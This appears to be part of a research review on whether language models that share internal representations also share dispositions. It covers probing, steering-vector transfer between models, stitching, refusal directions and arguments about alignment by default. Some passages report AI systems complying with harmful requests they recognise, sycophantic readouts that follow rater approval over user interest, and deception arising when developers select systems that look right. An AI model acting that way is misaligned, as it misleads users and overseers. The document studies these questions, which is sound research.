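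The state was easiest to decode when the model's moves followed from it least. After reasoning, the moves were closer to those the decoded belief implied, even though that belief had become less precise. Okcu and colleagues infer that the improvement did not simply come from a more precise estimate of the state.

#### How much rests on the inferred values

This result depends on how accurately the value model captures the AI model's preferences. The value model predicted 29.2% of moves, while random guessing among four moves would predict 25%, so it captured very little of what drives them. It might do no better than always naming the most common move, because the moves made without reasoning were heavily skewed towards some directions. A large $R$ could therefore mean that the AI model acted against its preferences, or that the value model failed to capture them. The value model also fitted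 better after reasoning, and a better fit would by itself tend to make the AI model's moves look more consistent with its values.

The two values of $R$ are also hard to compare. Okcu and colleagues fitted the value models separately before and after reasoning, and inferred values have no natural unit, so 0.467 and 0.268 may not be on the same scale. A belief spread over more squares can also reduce $R$ on its own, because averaging over those squares brings the values of the four moves closer together. $R$ still fell when the researchers varied how sharply the value model favoured better moves, and it fell from 0.316 to 0.199 in states new to the probes, but neither check removes these problems.

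A control experiment gives some evidence that the activations held more information than the model used. When the value model was fitted to the shortest-path moves instead of the model's own, it recovered those moves much better. In a related test with four rooms, accuracy rose from 45.4% to 96.0%. However, a function fitted to optimal moves may have learned the map, so the activations might have supplied little more than the position.

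#### The same facts, a different move

Okcu and colleagues obtained their more convincing evidence without a value model, by interrupting the model's reasoning at many points and forcing it to choose a move. For 46 decisions, they also asked it six factual questions at each point, such as whether there was a wall to the left. The preferred move changed 682 times, but at least one of the six answers switched between right and wrong in only 14 of those cases. In 66 of the 161 changes from a best move to a worse one, all six answers stayed correct. In three further cases, the model walked into a wall even though it correctly answered, when asked, that the way was blocked.

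The questions came in separate runs of the model, so a correct answer shows only that the model could extract the fact, not that it used the fact in choosing the move. Still, the results are direct evidence that the same information need not lead to the same action.

The model's written reasoning influenced its move much more than edits to its activations did. In one experiment, the researchers gave the model one grid together with the beginning of its reasoning about another. The move that fitted that reasoning got an average probability of 0.60 to 0.67, compared with 0.13 to 0.17 for the move the model had made on the grid in the prompt. Adding a direction linked to a particular move over the last 12 tokens of reasoning produced that move 3.6% of the time, the same as adding a random direction. Replacing all the activations over those tokens with those from another decision produced the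 other decision's move 20.8% of the time.

A reasoning model's readout of the prompt includes everything the model writes before it acts. The software chooses that text partly at random, so two runs of the same model on the same grid can start from identical representations and make different moves.

### Games with stated payoffs

Researchers do not have to infer values when the prompt states what each outcome is worth. In *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?*, Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu (2026) had three open-weight models (Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B) play repeated games in which two players each choose A or B each round. The prompt gave the payoffs and the history of play, but not the fixed probability with which the opponent chose A. The researchers trained a linear probe to estimate this probability from the activations at the last token of the prompt, just before the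 model chose.

A player's best move depends on the payoffs and on its estimate of what the opponent will do. Suppose move A earns 8 points against A and 2 against B, while B always earns 5. If the player estimates that the opponent will play A with probability 0.7, playing A earns an expected 0.7 × 8 + 0.3 × 2 = 6.2 points, so A is better. If the estimate is 0.4, A earns an expected 4.4 points, so B is better.

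The best response to the decoded estimate earned more than the model's own play in about 95% of 1,000 games. For Llama, this response achieved 96.2% of the improvement possible with perfect knowledge of the opponent's strategy. Llama's own play covered only 34.4% of the distance from random play to the best possible play.

The 95% figure is less impressive than it sounds because it compares the best response with the probabilities the model gave to the two moves, so a model that gave 90% to the better move would still count as falling short. The size of the loss is more informative, and Sobotka and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored only the model's most probable move. The model was also told that players may adapt their strategies, although this opponent never did, so some of the departure from the best response could have been reasonable.

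#### Does the model use what the probe reads?

Sobotka and colleagues argue that their conclusion holds even if the model never uses the estimate that the probe decodes. Their payoff comparison tests only whether the activations at the point of choice contain enough information to play better than the model did. They also point out that every later component of a transformer starts by applying a linear map to the activations, so that first step can access whatever a linear probe can read. If the model relies on another representation that lacks the estimate, they count that as one way of failing to turn information into action. They found the same shortfall in play when they replaced the probe's estimates with ones that the model had stated in words.

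The reply works as an answer to whether shared information leads to shared action. It explains less convincingly why one model plays badly, because a component that could read the estimate may never have learned to read it.

The opponent's strategy is also easy to estimate, because it is close to how often the opponent has played A so far. A linear predictor trained on the raw information in the prompt estimated it nearly as well as the probe did. The payoff result therefore shows that the models used their prompts poorly, but not that they had inferred anything hidden. On harder quantities, such as the game's equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither player can improve on alone), the raw predictor stayed near chance and the probe did better. The activations did contain something the model had computed about those quantities, but the payoff test concerned only the opponent's strategy.

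The estimate had some effect on play. When the researchers added the probe's direction to the activations, the models' play moved towards the intended target in about 70% of trials, compared with 50% by chance. In a poker game, gpt-oss 20B's play moved towards the target about as often as chance would predict.

The labels of the moves also influenced the model's choice. When the better move was called A, the model often gave it a probability above 0.9, but when it was called B, the probability was much lower and varied widely, even when the decoded estimate of the opponent clearly favoured B. Changing the labels showed that the model preferred the letter A itself, wherever it came in the list. A preference like this arises in the readout, so comparing two models' estimates of the opponent would not reveal it.

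More capable models may have a smaller gap. In GPT-5.4 mini, a newer OpenAI model, the gap largely closed with two moves to choose from but reopened with three.

### Facts and decisions

In the studies described so far, the models acted less well than their information allowed, but a model can also be right not to act on information it holds. Floro and Benedetto (2026), in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, tested how strongly models use cultural associations in two kinds of question. A factual question might ask whether the Holi festival is more associated with an Indian person, a Cambodian person, or neither. A decision question might ask whether a festival should choose a Chinese person or an equally experienced white American to give a talk on feng shui, or whether either would do.

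For each question, they computed the score

$$S = \log \frac{P(\text{neutral answer})}{P(\text{first person}) + P(\text{second person})},$$

and measured how much it fell when one of the two people had the related identity, compared with when neither did. The size of this fall is a measure of how strongly the association pulls the model away from the neutral answer. Both kinds of question use the same format and the same score, so this comparison is much closer to like for like than the clinical one.

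Across eight models (the base and post-trained versions of four), the association shifted answers to factual questions 3.3 to 6 times as much as answers to decision questions. The post-trained version of Gemma-2-9B chose the related identity on 89% of factual questions and 26% of decision questions. Floro and Benedetto conclude that the models have the knowledge but do not use it when they decide.

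The benchmark that supplied the scenarios scores the related identity as the correct choice, though Floro and Benedetto accept that this is a question of values. Many people would say that a festival should not choose between equally qualified speakers by ethnicity, and on that view the model is right not to act on the association it holds. This can't be the whole explanation, though, because the ratio was about as large in the base models. A direct question may simply bring out an association more than a scenario in which it is one of several considerations.

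Floro and Benedetto also found two or three attention heads in each model that help connect the cultural item with the related identity. Blocking that connection weakened the association's effect on decisions by 9% to 23% and on factual answers by 5% to 42%. The same heads therefore contribute to both, so the models do not retrieve the association in one part and decide whether to act on it in another.

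All eight models, which came from several developers, showed the same pattern. Models can therefore resemble each other in how weakly a piece of information affects their decisions, which is some evidence that similar models will act alike.

### Recognising harm and refusing

Researchers have found separate directions for a request's harmfulness and the model's refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied three post-trained models, two from the Llama family and one from Qwen. In these models, a few fixed markers after the user's request show that it has ended. Zhao and colleagues compared the activations at the last token of the request with those at the last marker, just before the model starts to reply.

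Researchers averaged a model's activations at two positions, the end of the request and the last marker, separately for harmful requests that it refused and harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which average was closer to each request that the model had handled wrongly. At the end of the request, harmful requests that the model had accepted were closer to the harmful average, and harmless requests that it had refused were closer to the harmless average. At the last marker, requests were instead closer to the average for requests that had received the same response. So the activations mostly reflected harmfulness at the end of the request and the coming response at the last marker.

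The model had often classified a request correctly a few tokens before the last marker, but then responded wrongly. This finding is more informative than the grouping by response at the last marker, which is not very surprising because the model is about to respond.

#### Two directions with opposite effects

Zhao and colleagues also took the average difference between the models' internal representations of harmful and harmless requests at the end of the request, and called this the harmfulness direction. Adding it to the representations of harmless requests could make the models refuse them, so the models use this information. They compared it with a refusal direction, taken from the last marker, in a test that separates judging a request harmful from refusing it. They followed a harmless request, such as how to "kill the lights" in a room, with a question about whether it could cause harm.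 The right answer is "No", which models also use to refuse.

Adding the harmfulness direction pushed the models towards answering "Certainly", as if the request were harmful. Adding the refusal direction still produced "No", though it should also have pushed them towards "Certainly" if it had made them treat the request as harmful. The refusal direction may do little more than make refusing words more likely, which fits Zhao and colleagues' view that it is a more superficial signal. They also found that the harmfulness direction varied more than the refusal direction between categories of risk, such as different kinds of crime, so the models represent harm in more detail than the decision to refuse.

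Since the harmfulness direction can cause refusal, there is some reason to expect two models that recognise harm in the same way to refuse similar requests. But the models' errors show that a model can comply with a request it recognises as harmful, or refuse one it does not. Post-training also affects how strongly recognising harm leads to refusal. Kabir and Tiganj likewise found that some models willing to comply with harmful requests still recognised the harm.

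The result also matters for comparing models. If researchers compared two chat models by averaging activations over all the tokens of a prompt, as Huh and colleagues did with captions, the last marker of a 40-token prompt would make up only one-fortieth of each average. The models could score as very similar because both distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, even if they differed at the position where refusal is easiest to detect.

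## Reading and steering one model with directions from another

The convergence studies compared activations, so they could not show whether models also turn activations into outputs in similar ways. A more direct test is to translate a direction from one model into another model's coordinates and see whether it has the same function there. Several groups have done this, and their results are the strongest evidence that models also converge in how they use their representations.

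### The direction that raises a word

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, Murphy and Brostow (2026) used the Jacobian lens to find the direction in each model's activations that most raises each word's score. They then asked whether these directions are arranged the same way in different models. Gurnee and colleagues had introduced the lens earlier in 2026 to study Anthropic's Claude models.

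The method starts with a passage of text, one layer of the model and one token. Each number in that token's activation vector affects the final vectors, both at that token and at every later one, from which the model computes its next words. The Jacobian is a table of these effects. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which number $i$ of a final vector changes when number $j$ of the activation changes slightly. The researchers added up the tables for the token itself and all later tokens, then averaged over starting tokens and, for most models, over 256 passages from Wikipedia:

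$$J_\ell = \operatorname{mean}_{\text{passages},\,p}\;\sum_{q=p}^{n} \frac{\partial f_q}{\partial h_p}.$$

Here $h_p$ is the activation vector at layer $\ell$ and position $p$, $f_q$ is the final vector at position $q$, and $n$ is the last position in the passage. Each word $t$ also has a row $u_t$ in the model's final matrix, which gives the word's score when multiplied by the final vector. (The method folds in the fixed part of the last normalisation step and treats the rest as constant.) Multiplying the two gives the word's J-lens vector:

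$$v_t = J_\ell^\top u_t.$$

Suppose activations and final vectors had only two numbers each, and the averaged Jacobian had rows (1, 0.5) and (0, 2). A word whose row is (1, 1) would then have the J-lens vector (1, 2.5). Adding 0.1 to the second activation would raise the word's score by 0.25, while adding 0.1 to the first would raise it by 0.1.

Because the J-lens vector depends on all the layers after $\ell$, it carries information about the readout that ordinary comparisons of activations leave out.

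### How well the directions agree

The study covered 45 open-weight models, of which 23 were base language models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama-3 and Gemma-3) with between 160 million and 32 billion parameters. For each language model, Murphy and Brostow took the J-lens vectors of 1,456 common words, subtracted their average, and made a table of the cosines between every pair of the resulting vectors. They then compared the tables between models, including 207 pairs from different families, using a version of CKA that corrects for the inflated scores unrelated vectors would otherwise receive.

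| What the researchers compared | Average CKA across families |
|---|---|
| J-lens vectors at the first block of layers | 0.50 |
| J-lens vectors in late layers (87% of the way through) | 0.78 |
| Output vectors alone, ignoring all the layers before them | 0.64 |
| Late J-lens vectors after resetting the layers to random weights (ten models) | 0.57 |
| Activations in late layers | 0.76 |
| J-lens vectors with the words shuffled | about 0.002 |

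Much of the agreement comes from the output vectors, since models that have learned to predict similar text give similar rows to similar words. The layers in between also contribute: when the researchers removed the part of each table that the output vectors could explain, the remainder still agreed at 0.40 in early layers and 0.54 in late ones. Removing shared statistics about which words occur together lowered the late-layer score only to 0.72, so those statistics did not explain the result.

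Agreement between the models was weakest at the first block, where almost all the computation from representation to output remains, and stronger in late layers, where little of it remains.

CKA in late layers rose by about 0.05 for each tenfold increase in parameters, and neighbour overlap rose by 0.068. Most of the growth in CKA came below 1 billion parameters, and it levelled off in larger models.

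### Carrying a direction across

If two models have similar tables of cosines, one model's J-lens vectors might be a rotated copy of the other's. To test this, Murphy and Brostow fitted the rotation that best lined up the two models' vectors for 6,000 words, then applied it to the first model's vectors for 300 words with unrelated stems. They added each rotated vector to the second model's activations as it read ordinary text. Across 56 ordered pairs of models, the intended word became the most probable next word in more than 96% of late-layer tests, about as often as when they used the second model's own vector.

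The researchers also measured how steering towards one word affected others. Pushing a model towards "dog" should raise "puppy" more than "carburetor". They ranked 2,499 other words by how much each rose when they steered with the rotated vector, and again when they steered with the receiving model's own vector. The two rankings correlated at 0.72 in late layers. The best linear map, which can stretch and shear as well as rotate, reached 0.78, so the rotation achieved 92% of that score.

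The 92% is a ratio of two correlations, and it does not compare how two models respond. In both rankings, the receiving model does all the computation after the push, so a high correlation shows that the borrowed direction is close to the model's own. Murphy and Brostow also compared the responses of two models by steering each with its own vector for the same word and checking whether the same other words rose. Those rankings correlated at only 0.44 to 0.51. That is far above chance and is the most direct evidence that models respond alike, but it is much weaker evidence than the 92%.

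#### Why a rotation might be enough

Braun and colleagues showed that stretching a linear network's hidden layer changes the layer's geometry but not the network's outputs if the readout reverses the stretch. Transformers have less of this freedom because each layer rescales its input vectors to a fixed length before using them.

For example, suppose a model doubled the first of its two activations before rescaling them to length √2. The vector (1, 1), which rescaling alone would leave unchanged, becomes (2, 1) and then about (1.26, 0.63). The vectors (√2, 0) and (0, √2) come out unchanged, because doubling the first activation doesn't alter their direction. To undo the doubling, a later layer would need a linear map that turns (1.26, 0.63) back into (1, 1) and leaves the other two vectors alone. No such map exists, because a linear map that leaves those two alone leaves every vector alone.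 Murphy and Brostow prove that, in general, only rotations and uniform rescaling can be undone, apart from a shift that does not affect J-lens vectors.

This makes the angles between a model's J-lens vectors meaningful, but it constrains one model at a time, so it can't explain why two models end up with the same angles. Murphy and Brostow conjecture that the Platonic Representation Hypothesis explains this, and they leave testing it to later work. The proof limits how far two models with the same outputs can differ in geometry, but not how far two models with the same geometry can differ in their outputs.

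### From text to pictures

The same method works, less completely, between language models and models that handle images. Murphy and Brostow took the vector for "elephant" minus the vector for "dog" from Llama-3.1-8B, which was trained only on text. They rotated it and added it to the part of Qwen3-VL, a model that answers questions about pictures, that processes a photograph of a dog. Qwen3-VL then identified the animal as an elephant. When they used a picture of two dogs side by side and added the vector to only one half, the model named the new object in that half alone in 92% of tests, which included other objects and source models. Without steering, this almost never happened.

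Rotated vectors also steered the image generator SDXL, which drew the new object in 55% of images, compared with 66% using the best linear map and 89% using SDXL's own vector. Rotated GloVe vectors, an older kind of word vector computed only from which words occur together, reached 43%. Much of what transfers is therefore information about which words have similar meanings.

Qwen3-VL and SDXL both learned from pictures paired with text, which might explain the match. Murphy and Brostow therefore also tested 19 image classifiers trained to sort photographs into numbered classes without any text. Rotated vectors from language models raised the odds of the intended class about twentyfold, and all 437 pairs of classifier and language model showed an effect in both directions. But in log-odds, the effect was only 20% to 23% of what the receiving model's own vector achieved, and when the vector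 went from language model to classifier, related classes shared two-thirds of the rise. Video classifiers agreed more closely among themselves. A rotated vector made the intended action the top prediction for 48% to 68% of clips, compared with at most 0.2% for a rotation fitted on shuffled actions.

DINOv2 and DINOv3 did not follow the pattern. Both learn from pictures without labels, and the researchers added a single linear layer to each so that it could name classes. The networks' activations matched those of language models reasonably well, with a neighbour overlap of 0.215. Their J-lens vectors scored only 0.140, below the 0.174 from the same networks with random weights in their layers. The networks therefore had representations similar to those of language models but did not link them to outputs in a similar way. However, they had never been trained to produce those outputs, and a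 self-supervised video model with a larger trained classifier did match. This suggests that the shared link comes from training the whole path on similar targets. Post-training puts that part of the argument in doubt.

### Can the Jacobian comparison detect a choice?

Murphy and Brostow conclude that models converge "also in how they act on" their representations. In their paper, acting means that a small push to the activations changes the scores of words. A disposition concerns which action a model takes in a situation without such a push, and two models can differ in this in several ways while their J-lens vectors agree.

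The simplest such difference is a threshold. In the formula that Wang and colleagues used, changing the threshold $\tau$ can make a rare behaviour common for the same input, but a small change in the representation still shifts the log-odds by the same amount. Because a derivative drops any constant, two models that differ only in $\tau$ would have the same J-lens vector for that behaviour, even if one usually shows it and the other usually doesn't.

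A difference in weights can also go undetected. The three pesticide models represented the help and harm of each action identically and differed only in the weight −λ they put on harm. The J-lens vector for each action has 1 and −λ in that action's two places and zeros everywhere else. So within each model, whatever λ is, the vectors for any two actions are perpendicular and equally long, and the table of cosines is the same for all three models. Rotating and uniformly rescaling one model's vectors would map them exactly onto another's, yet the models choose three different actions.

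Murphy and Brostow also report a measure that would usually detect this second difference. It weights each direction by how much the activations vary along it on ordinary web text, so it shows which words' scores rise and fall together. Base models from different families reached a CKA of 0.91 in late layers on this measure, which is better evidence than the 0.78 that they use their representations in similar ways. The measure still cannot detect a threshold, because adding a constant to a word's score doesn't change when the score rises and falls.

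Averaging can also hide effects on rare decisions. Suppose a model's representation of harm has an effect of 5 on its refusal score in one context out of a thousand, when a user asks for something dangerous, and no effect in the rest. The average effect is 0.005, which is hard to distinguish from zero. The Jacobians were computed on Wikipedia passages, which don't contain requests that the model could refuse.

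The study used only lowercase words longer than three letters and left out the very common words that such studies usually exclude. These rules exclude "I", "No" and "Yes", which are among the most likely ways for a model to begin a refusal or an agreement. Nearly two-thirds of the 1,456 words were nouns. The study shows that the directions leading to words such as "elephant" and "wardrobe" correspond across models, but it hardly tests the tokens on which many decisions depend.

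The researchers also did not compare any base model with its own post-trained version. Their 23 language models had all been trained to predict text, so identifiability theory already gives a reason for their outputs to respond alike. Comparing a base model with its assistant version would show whether J-lens agreement falls when developers deliberately change a model's dispositions.

*Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings* (Lee, Weber and colleagues, 2025) compared the cosines between the output vectors of 20,000 tokens in different versions of Llama-3. The base and instruction-tuned versions always correlated at close to 1, so post-training barely changed the angles between these vectors. Since output vectors alone account for much of the J-lens agreement, a good part of that agreement would probably survive post-training however much the model's behaviour changed.

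### Reading a concept and changing it

Each J-lens vector corresponds to a single word. For broader concepts, such as truthfulness, researchers often use the same direction for probing and steering. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested whether the same direction is best for both in three chat models from different developers: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B.

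Let $\Delta\mu$ be the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it, and let $\Sigma_W$ be a table of how much the activations vary within each of the two groups. Sadeghi and Becker built a range of directions

$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu,$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix and λ is a setting between zero and infinity (unrelated to the weight on harm in the pesticide example). Suppose the mean difference is (1, 1), but the second activation varies nine times as much within each group as the first. With λ near 0 the direction is about (1, 0.11), because a probe does best to ignore the noisy activation. With λ equal to the average variance, which is 5 here, it is (1, 0.43). As λ grows, the direction approaches (1, 1), the plain mean difference.

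A stronger push has a larger effect, so the researchers compared the directions at strengths that caused the same side effect, measured by how much each push changed the model's next-token probabilities on unrelated text.

Probing worked best when λ was near the average variance, while steering worked best with directions closer to the mean difference. This held in 59 of 60 combinations of model, layer and concept (truthfulness or sentiment), although in four of the 59 the ranges of near-best directions overlapped. For truthfulness, the best probe direction shifted the model's preference for the true answer only 21% to 64% as much as the mean difference did. For sentiment, the difference was smaller, and the best probe steered about as well as the mean difference. In the clearest case, Gemma, the mean difference for truthfulness was barely better than chance as a probe (AUROC 0.60) but still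 changed the model's answers.

These results complicate comparisons between models, since two models could agree about how to read a concept and disagree about what changes behaviour.

#### Carrying both roles between models

To compare models, Sadeghi and Becker fitted a linear map between each pair on neutral text with no concept labels. A probe and a steering direction need different treatment. A steering direction is a change in activations, so the map $M_{A\to B}$ carries it straight from model A to model B. A probe $w$ is a way of scoring activations, and B's activations must first go back into A's coordinates. Since $h_A \approx M_{B\to A}h_B$ apart from a constant,

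$$w \cdot h_A \approx (M_{B\to A}^\top w)\cdot h_B,$$

which means that $M_{B\to A}^\top w$ is the corresponding probe in B.

A probe taken from another model kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the receiving model's own probe. A steering direction taken from another model kept 44% to 93% of the effect of the receiving model's own direction. In 11 of 12 cases (six ordered pairs of models, two concepts each), the steering direction kept a smaller share than the probe. But nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive by the researchers' preset criteria, mostly because the steering share fell between the cut-offs for weak and strong transfer.

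The AUROC scale may also account for part of the gap. The models' own probes were nearly perfect, and near the top of the scale a probe can lose a third of its separation between the two groups and still keep about 85% of its above-chance score. When Sadeghi and Becker measured the separation itself, borrowed probes kept 65% to 79% of it, and the gap remained in nine of the 12 cases instead of 11. The maps also fitted texts about the concepts less well than neutral text, so part of the lost steering may come from the maps. All 12 cases came from three models, so one unusual model could affect many of them.

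The size of the steering loss is therefore uncertain, but borrowed directions usually worked. Two sentiment directions carried into Gemma had about 70% of the effect of Gemma's own mean difference, even though they were far from aligned with it (cosines of −0.17 and −0.02). Comparing angles would have missed this similarity in function.

The researchers also steered the models towards saying that they did not know the answers to factual questions. They asked each question several times to see how consistently a model repeated its wrong answers. Steering increased the share of errors replaced by an admission of ignorance by 18 to 44 percentage points when the model repeated the error less consistently, but by only 2 to 5 points when it repeated the error almost every time. Whether steering changes an action depends on how firmly the model favours its current one, as the margin guarantee for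 final vectors also implies. Two models that share a direction for "unknown" can therefore respond differently to the same question. The three models agreed only moderately on which questions they could answer, scoring 0.56 to 0.65 on a scale where 1 is full agreement and 0 is chance.

### Stitching two models together

Stitching transfers a whole activation vector, instead of one direction, from the early layers of one model to the late layers of another. In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) stitched together two models of different sizes from the same family. They trained a map from each model's activations to the other's, with a penalty that encouraged each map to undo the other. They then scored the stitched models by their loss, the average negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct next token, so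 lower is better.

| Early layers from | Late layers from | Hybrid's loss | Loss of the model supplying the late layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 70M | Pythia 160M | 3.99 | 3.14 |
| Pythia 160M | Pythia 70M | 4.21 | 3.60 |
| GPT-2 small | GPT-2 medium | 3.08 | 2.77 |
| GPT-2 medium | GPT-2 small | 3.35 | 3.07 |
| Gemma-2 2B | Gemma-2 9B | 3.28 | 2.36 |
| Gemma-2 9B | Gemma-2 2B | 2.73 | 2.52 |

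The hybrids did far better than guessing evenly among 50,000 tokens, which would give a loss of 10.8, so the late layers of one model can clearly use most of what the early layers of another provide. But every hybrid predicted text worse than both of its parents, although the difference in loss was only 0.01 for the best one. The hybrid that ends in Gemma-2 9B gave the correct token, on a geometric average, only about two-fifths of the probability that the 9B model gave it.

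We cannot tell from these scores which model's disposition a hybrid has. The loss averages over every token of ordinary web text, and the few tokens at which a model would refuse or comply hardly affect it. Most of the models are also small base models, which have little of an assistant's disposition to pass on. Brown and colleagues stitched copies of BERT that handled trick sentences well to copies that handled them badly, but they too scored the hybrids on ordinary sentences. The hybrids' drop in accuracy shows that the halves were incompatible, but not which half controlled how the hybrids handled trick sentences.

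Chen and colleagues used the same maps to transfer single directions. Probes trained on Pythia 70M worked on Pythia 160M nearly as well as probes trained on that model. Steering was less reliable. They took the direction that makes one Gemma-2 model answer in a particular language and moved it to a Gemma-2 model of a different size. It worked well for some languages and barely at all for others, and tended to work better for more common ones. Steering models to follow general formatting instructions gave weaker results.

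### Directions for refusal and character

The transfer studies most relevant to alignment moved directions for traits from one model to another. Lee and colleagues took steering vectors for refusal, corrigibility (willingness to let people change one's goals), sycophancy, survival instinct and three other behaviours from the 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama-3 and used them to steer the 8-billion-parameter version. They fitted their linear map only on the two models' output vectors for 100,000 tokens, so nothing about these behaviours went into it.

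Each test question offered two answers, one of which showed the behaviour. A corrigibility question, for example, asks whether the model would accept a change to its priorities that alters its original goals. As the researchers increased the strength of a borrowed vector, the probability of the answer showing the behaviour usually followed a curve similar to the one produced by the model's own vector. However, the models shared a tokeniser and probably much of their training data. Choosing between two printed answers is also very different from acting on a goal. Some of the effect may come from the vectors making particular words more likely. The tokens closest to the vector for preferring immediate rewards included "simpler" and "straightforward", and those closest to its reverse included "wait" and "delay".

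Murphy and Brostow extracted vectors for seven character traits from the replies of four instruction-tuned models from different developers. They carried each model's vectors to the other models with a rotation of activations fitted on 6,000 unrelated words. The transferred vectors moved every testable trait in the expected direction and had, on average, 57% of the effect of the receiving model's own vectors (95% interval 38% to 78%). This fits Liu and colleagues' finding that Olmo and Qwen models arrange values in similar ways, and it also shows that directions in the shared arrangement can change behaviour in more than one model.

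A shared direction doesn't determine how often a model shows the trait. Suppose one model refuses a certain request 5% of the time and another refuses it 50% of the time, and the same borrowed vector adds 2 to the log-odds of refusing in each. The first would then refuse 28% of the time and the second 88%, because they started at different rates. The steering experiments measure the shift the vector causes, but not the starting rate, which comes from each model's own training.

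## Which alignment properties shared representations could constrain

Some alignment researchers hope that shared representations will make it easier to build AI systems that do what people intend. If capable models learn the concepts people use, they will already have concepts of honesty and harm, and later training will only need to get them to use those concepts when choosing actions. The transfer experiments support part of this hope, but they don't show how often each model displays a trait without steering.

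### Alignment by default

John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, made the optimistic case in *Alignment By Default* (2020). He begins by imagining a simulation that tracks every molecule in a group of people and so predicts everything they do. In one sense the simulation contains their values, but nobody could direct another program to pursue them without knowing which patterns of molecules amount to valuing something. Good predictions alone therefore do not guarantee a usable concept of human values.

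Networks cannot track every molecule, so they have to summarise. Wentworth argues that they keep the information that matters at a distance. For a tree, that includes its presence but not the exact positions of its molecules. He calls such a summary a natural abstraction, and notes that networks trained only to predict often represent "tree" with a single unit or direction. Because predicting people partly depends on knowing their values, he gave a probability of about 70% that a broad class of predictive systems would develop a simple internal model of human values.

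In the second step, developers train the system on data about what people want, such as ratings of its answers. Ratings only approximate what people want, so a system that fits them perfectly also learns the raters' mistakes. Wentworth hopes that if the system already has a model of human values, using it will be the easiest way to score well, and the system will do that instead of modelling the raters. He gave this a 10% to 20% chance if the first step succeeds. His estimates for the two steps combine to 7% to 14%, and he put the whole path at about 10% in the short term and perhaps half that in the long term.

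Whether the second step succeeds depends on the readout. Suppose a model's activations contain two numbers for each possible answer, one for how well it serves the user and one for how much a rater would like it. Training could make the readout follow either number. Two models with identical activations could therefore give different answers, one warning the man about his wedding speech and the other calling it lovely.

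Wentworth says that the ratings must be good enough to make human values a useful guide, but too crude for the system to work out how the raters behave. He accepts that there may be no level of quality that meets both conditions. Suppose the answer that better serves the user's interest is also the one raters like more in 98% of comparisons, and raters choose the answer they like 90% of the time, with their errors falling at random. A readout that follows the user's interest then matches 88.4% of the ratings, and one that follows the raters' liking matches 90%. Among 50 comparisons, only about one distinguishes the two readouts, so training could produce either. Among 10,000, about 200 do, and the ratings agree with the raters' liking in about 180 of them. Collecting more ratings of the same kind therefore makes training more likely to produce the readout that follows the raters' liking,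 despite the random errors.

Wentworth expected this path to fail mainly through deception, though not necessarily deliberate deception. If developers try many systems and keep the ones that seem to work, they select for systems that look right. He also warned that nobody could be sure the path had worked.

#### Wentworth's later view

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth still expected strong AI systems to share most human concepts. He gave a probability of 10% to 20% to the opposite view, which he attributes to Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk. But in the comments he wrote that he did not expect current training methods to reliably give an AI the goals its builders intend, which fits the low probability he gave the second step in 2020. He placed more hope in techniques such as finding the search process inside a model and giving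 it a new target.

*Convergence of abstractions* suggests a similar approach, in which developers would build a fairly simple optimiser and point it at the model's representation of human values. It calls this "far from a sufficient plan" for building safe superintelligence.

Others think the second step is going better than Wentworth expected. The blogger agarriga argues in *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, from experience with language models, that they are already mostly trying to do what their users want. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith notes in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* that fairly basic training on human feedback has produced good behaviour that carries over reasonably well to new situations. This evidence concerns the actions of whole models after post-training, so it supports the second step without relying on similar representations.

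### Whether the shared concepts are the right ones

Models may share concepts because they all learn from people. People choose what to photograph and write about, so image and language models both learn about the world as people see it. In that case, convergence results from how developers currently train models, and it could end if later systems learned mainly from simulations or their own experience. Reinforcement learning already trains models on their own outputs, so two models that began with much the same text can then learn from increasingly different data.

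This objection weakens the claim that any capable system must share our concepts. It is a much weaker objection to the claim that present models have them, because a model trained on human text needs human concepts to predict that text.

*Convergent abstraction hypothesis*, a May 2026 essay on the forum LessWrong, argues that learning systems arrive at similar concepts when their data and the pressures on them are similar, and that the match can fail when either changes. It compares this to the body shapes of animals. Sharks and dolphins have similar shapes because both need to swim fast, but squid hunt in the same water with a different body because they have no backbone.

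The essay's main example is image classifiers, which label ordinary photographs much as people do. But an attacker can make a barely visible change to a picture of an apple that causes the classifier to label it a toaster. The essay describes work by Fort and colleagues, who trained classifiers to give consistent answers at several resolutions. Attackers then had to change the pictures in ways that made sense to people, for example by adding a dark outline to a cloud so that it resembled a snowy mountain. The classifiers' concepts already matched human ones on ordinary photographs, but this training made them match much better under attack.

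The essay applies the same reasoning to moral concepts. A model's concept of goodness might match ours in almost every ordinary case but differ in ways that become serious when a powerful system tries to maximise the model's version. The convergence experiments cannot rule this out, because they used ordinary photographs and text and did not search for inputs on which the models' concepts would differ.

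In a comment on Wentworth's 2024 post, Yudkowsky wrote that AI systems may well have something like our concept of an electron. He expects less agreement about concepts connected with action, and least about those that depend on the thinker's own mind. For example, an AI might have no general notion of "easy to understand" because it has nothing like human effort. He places human values and corrigibility among these concepts. Another commenter replied that human behaviour also depends on human minds, so a system that predicts people well should represent their values fairly explicitly.

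The evidence from language models does not settle this disagreement. Most of the words in Murphy and Brostow's study were nouns such as "elephant", which Yudkowsky would expect to match. Liu and colleagues found that models from two developers arrange 66 values in similar ways, but they did not compare the models with people, so the models could share a concept of honesty that differs from ours.

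### Which goals shared concepts rule out

A system cannot aim at something it cannot represent, so shared concepts place some limit on its goals. Carlsmith gives the example of natural selection, which could not make people want to spread their genes as such because people had no concept of genetic fitness until recently. But this limit leaves most goals available, since a system with a concept of cruelty could seek cruelty as well as avoid it. If a system has ten concepts and can promote, oppose or ignore what each one describes, it has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, possible combinations, without counting how strongly it cares about each.

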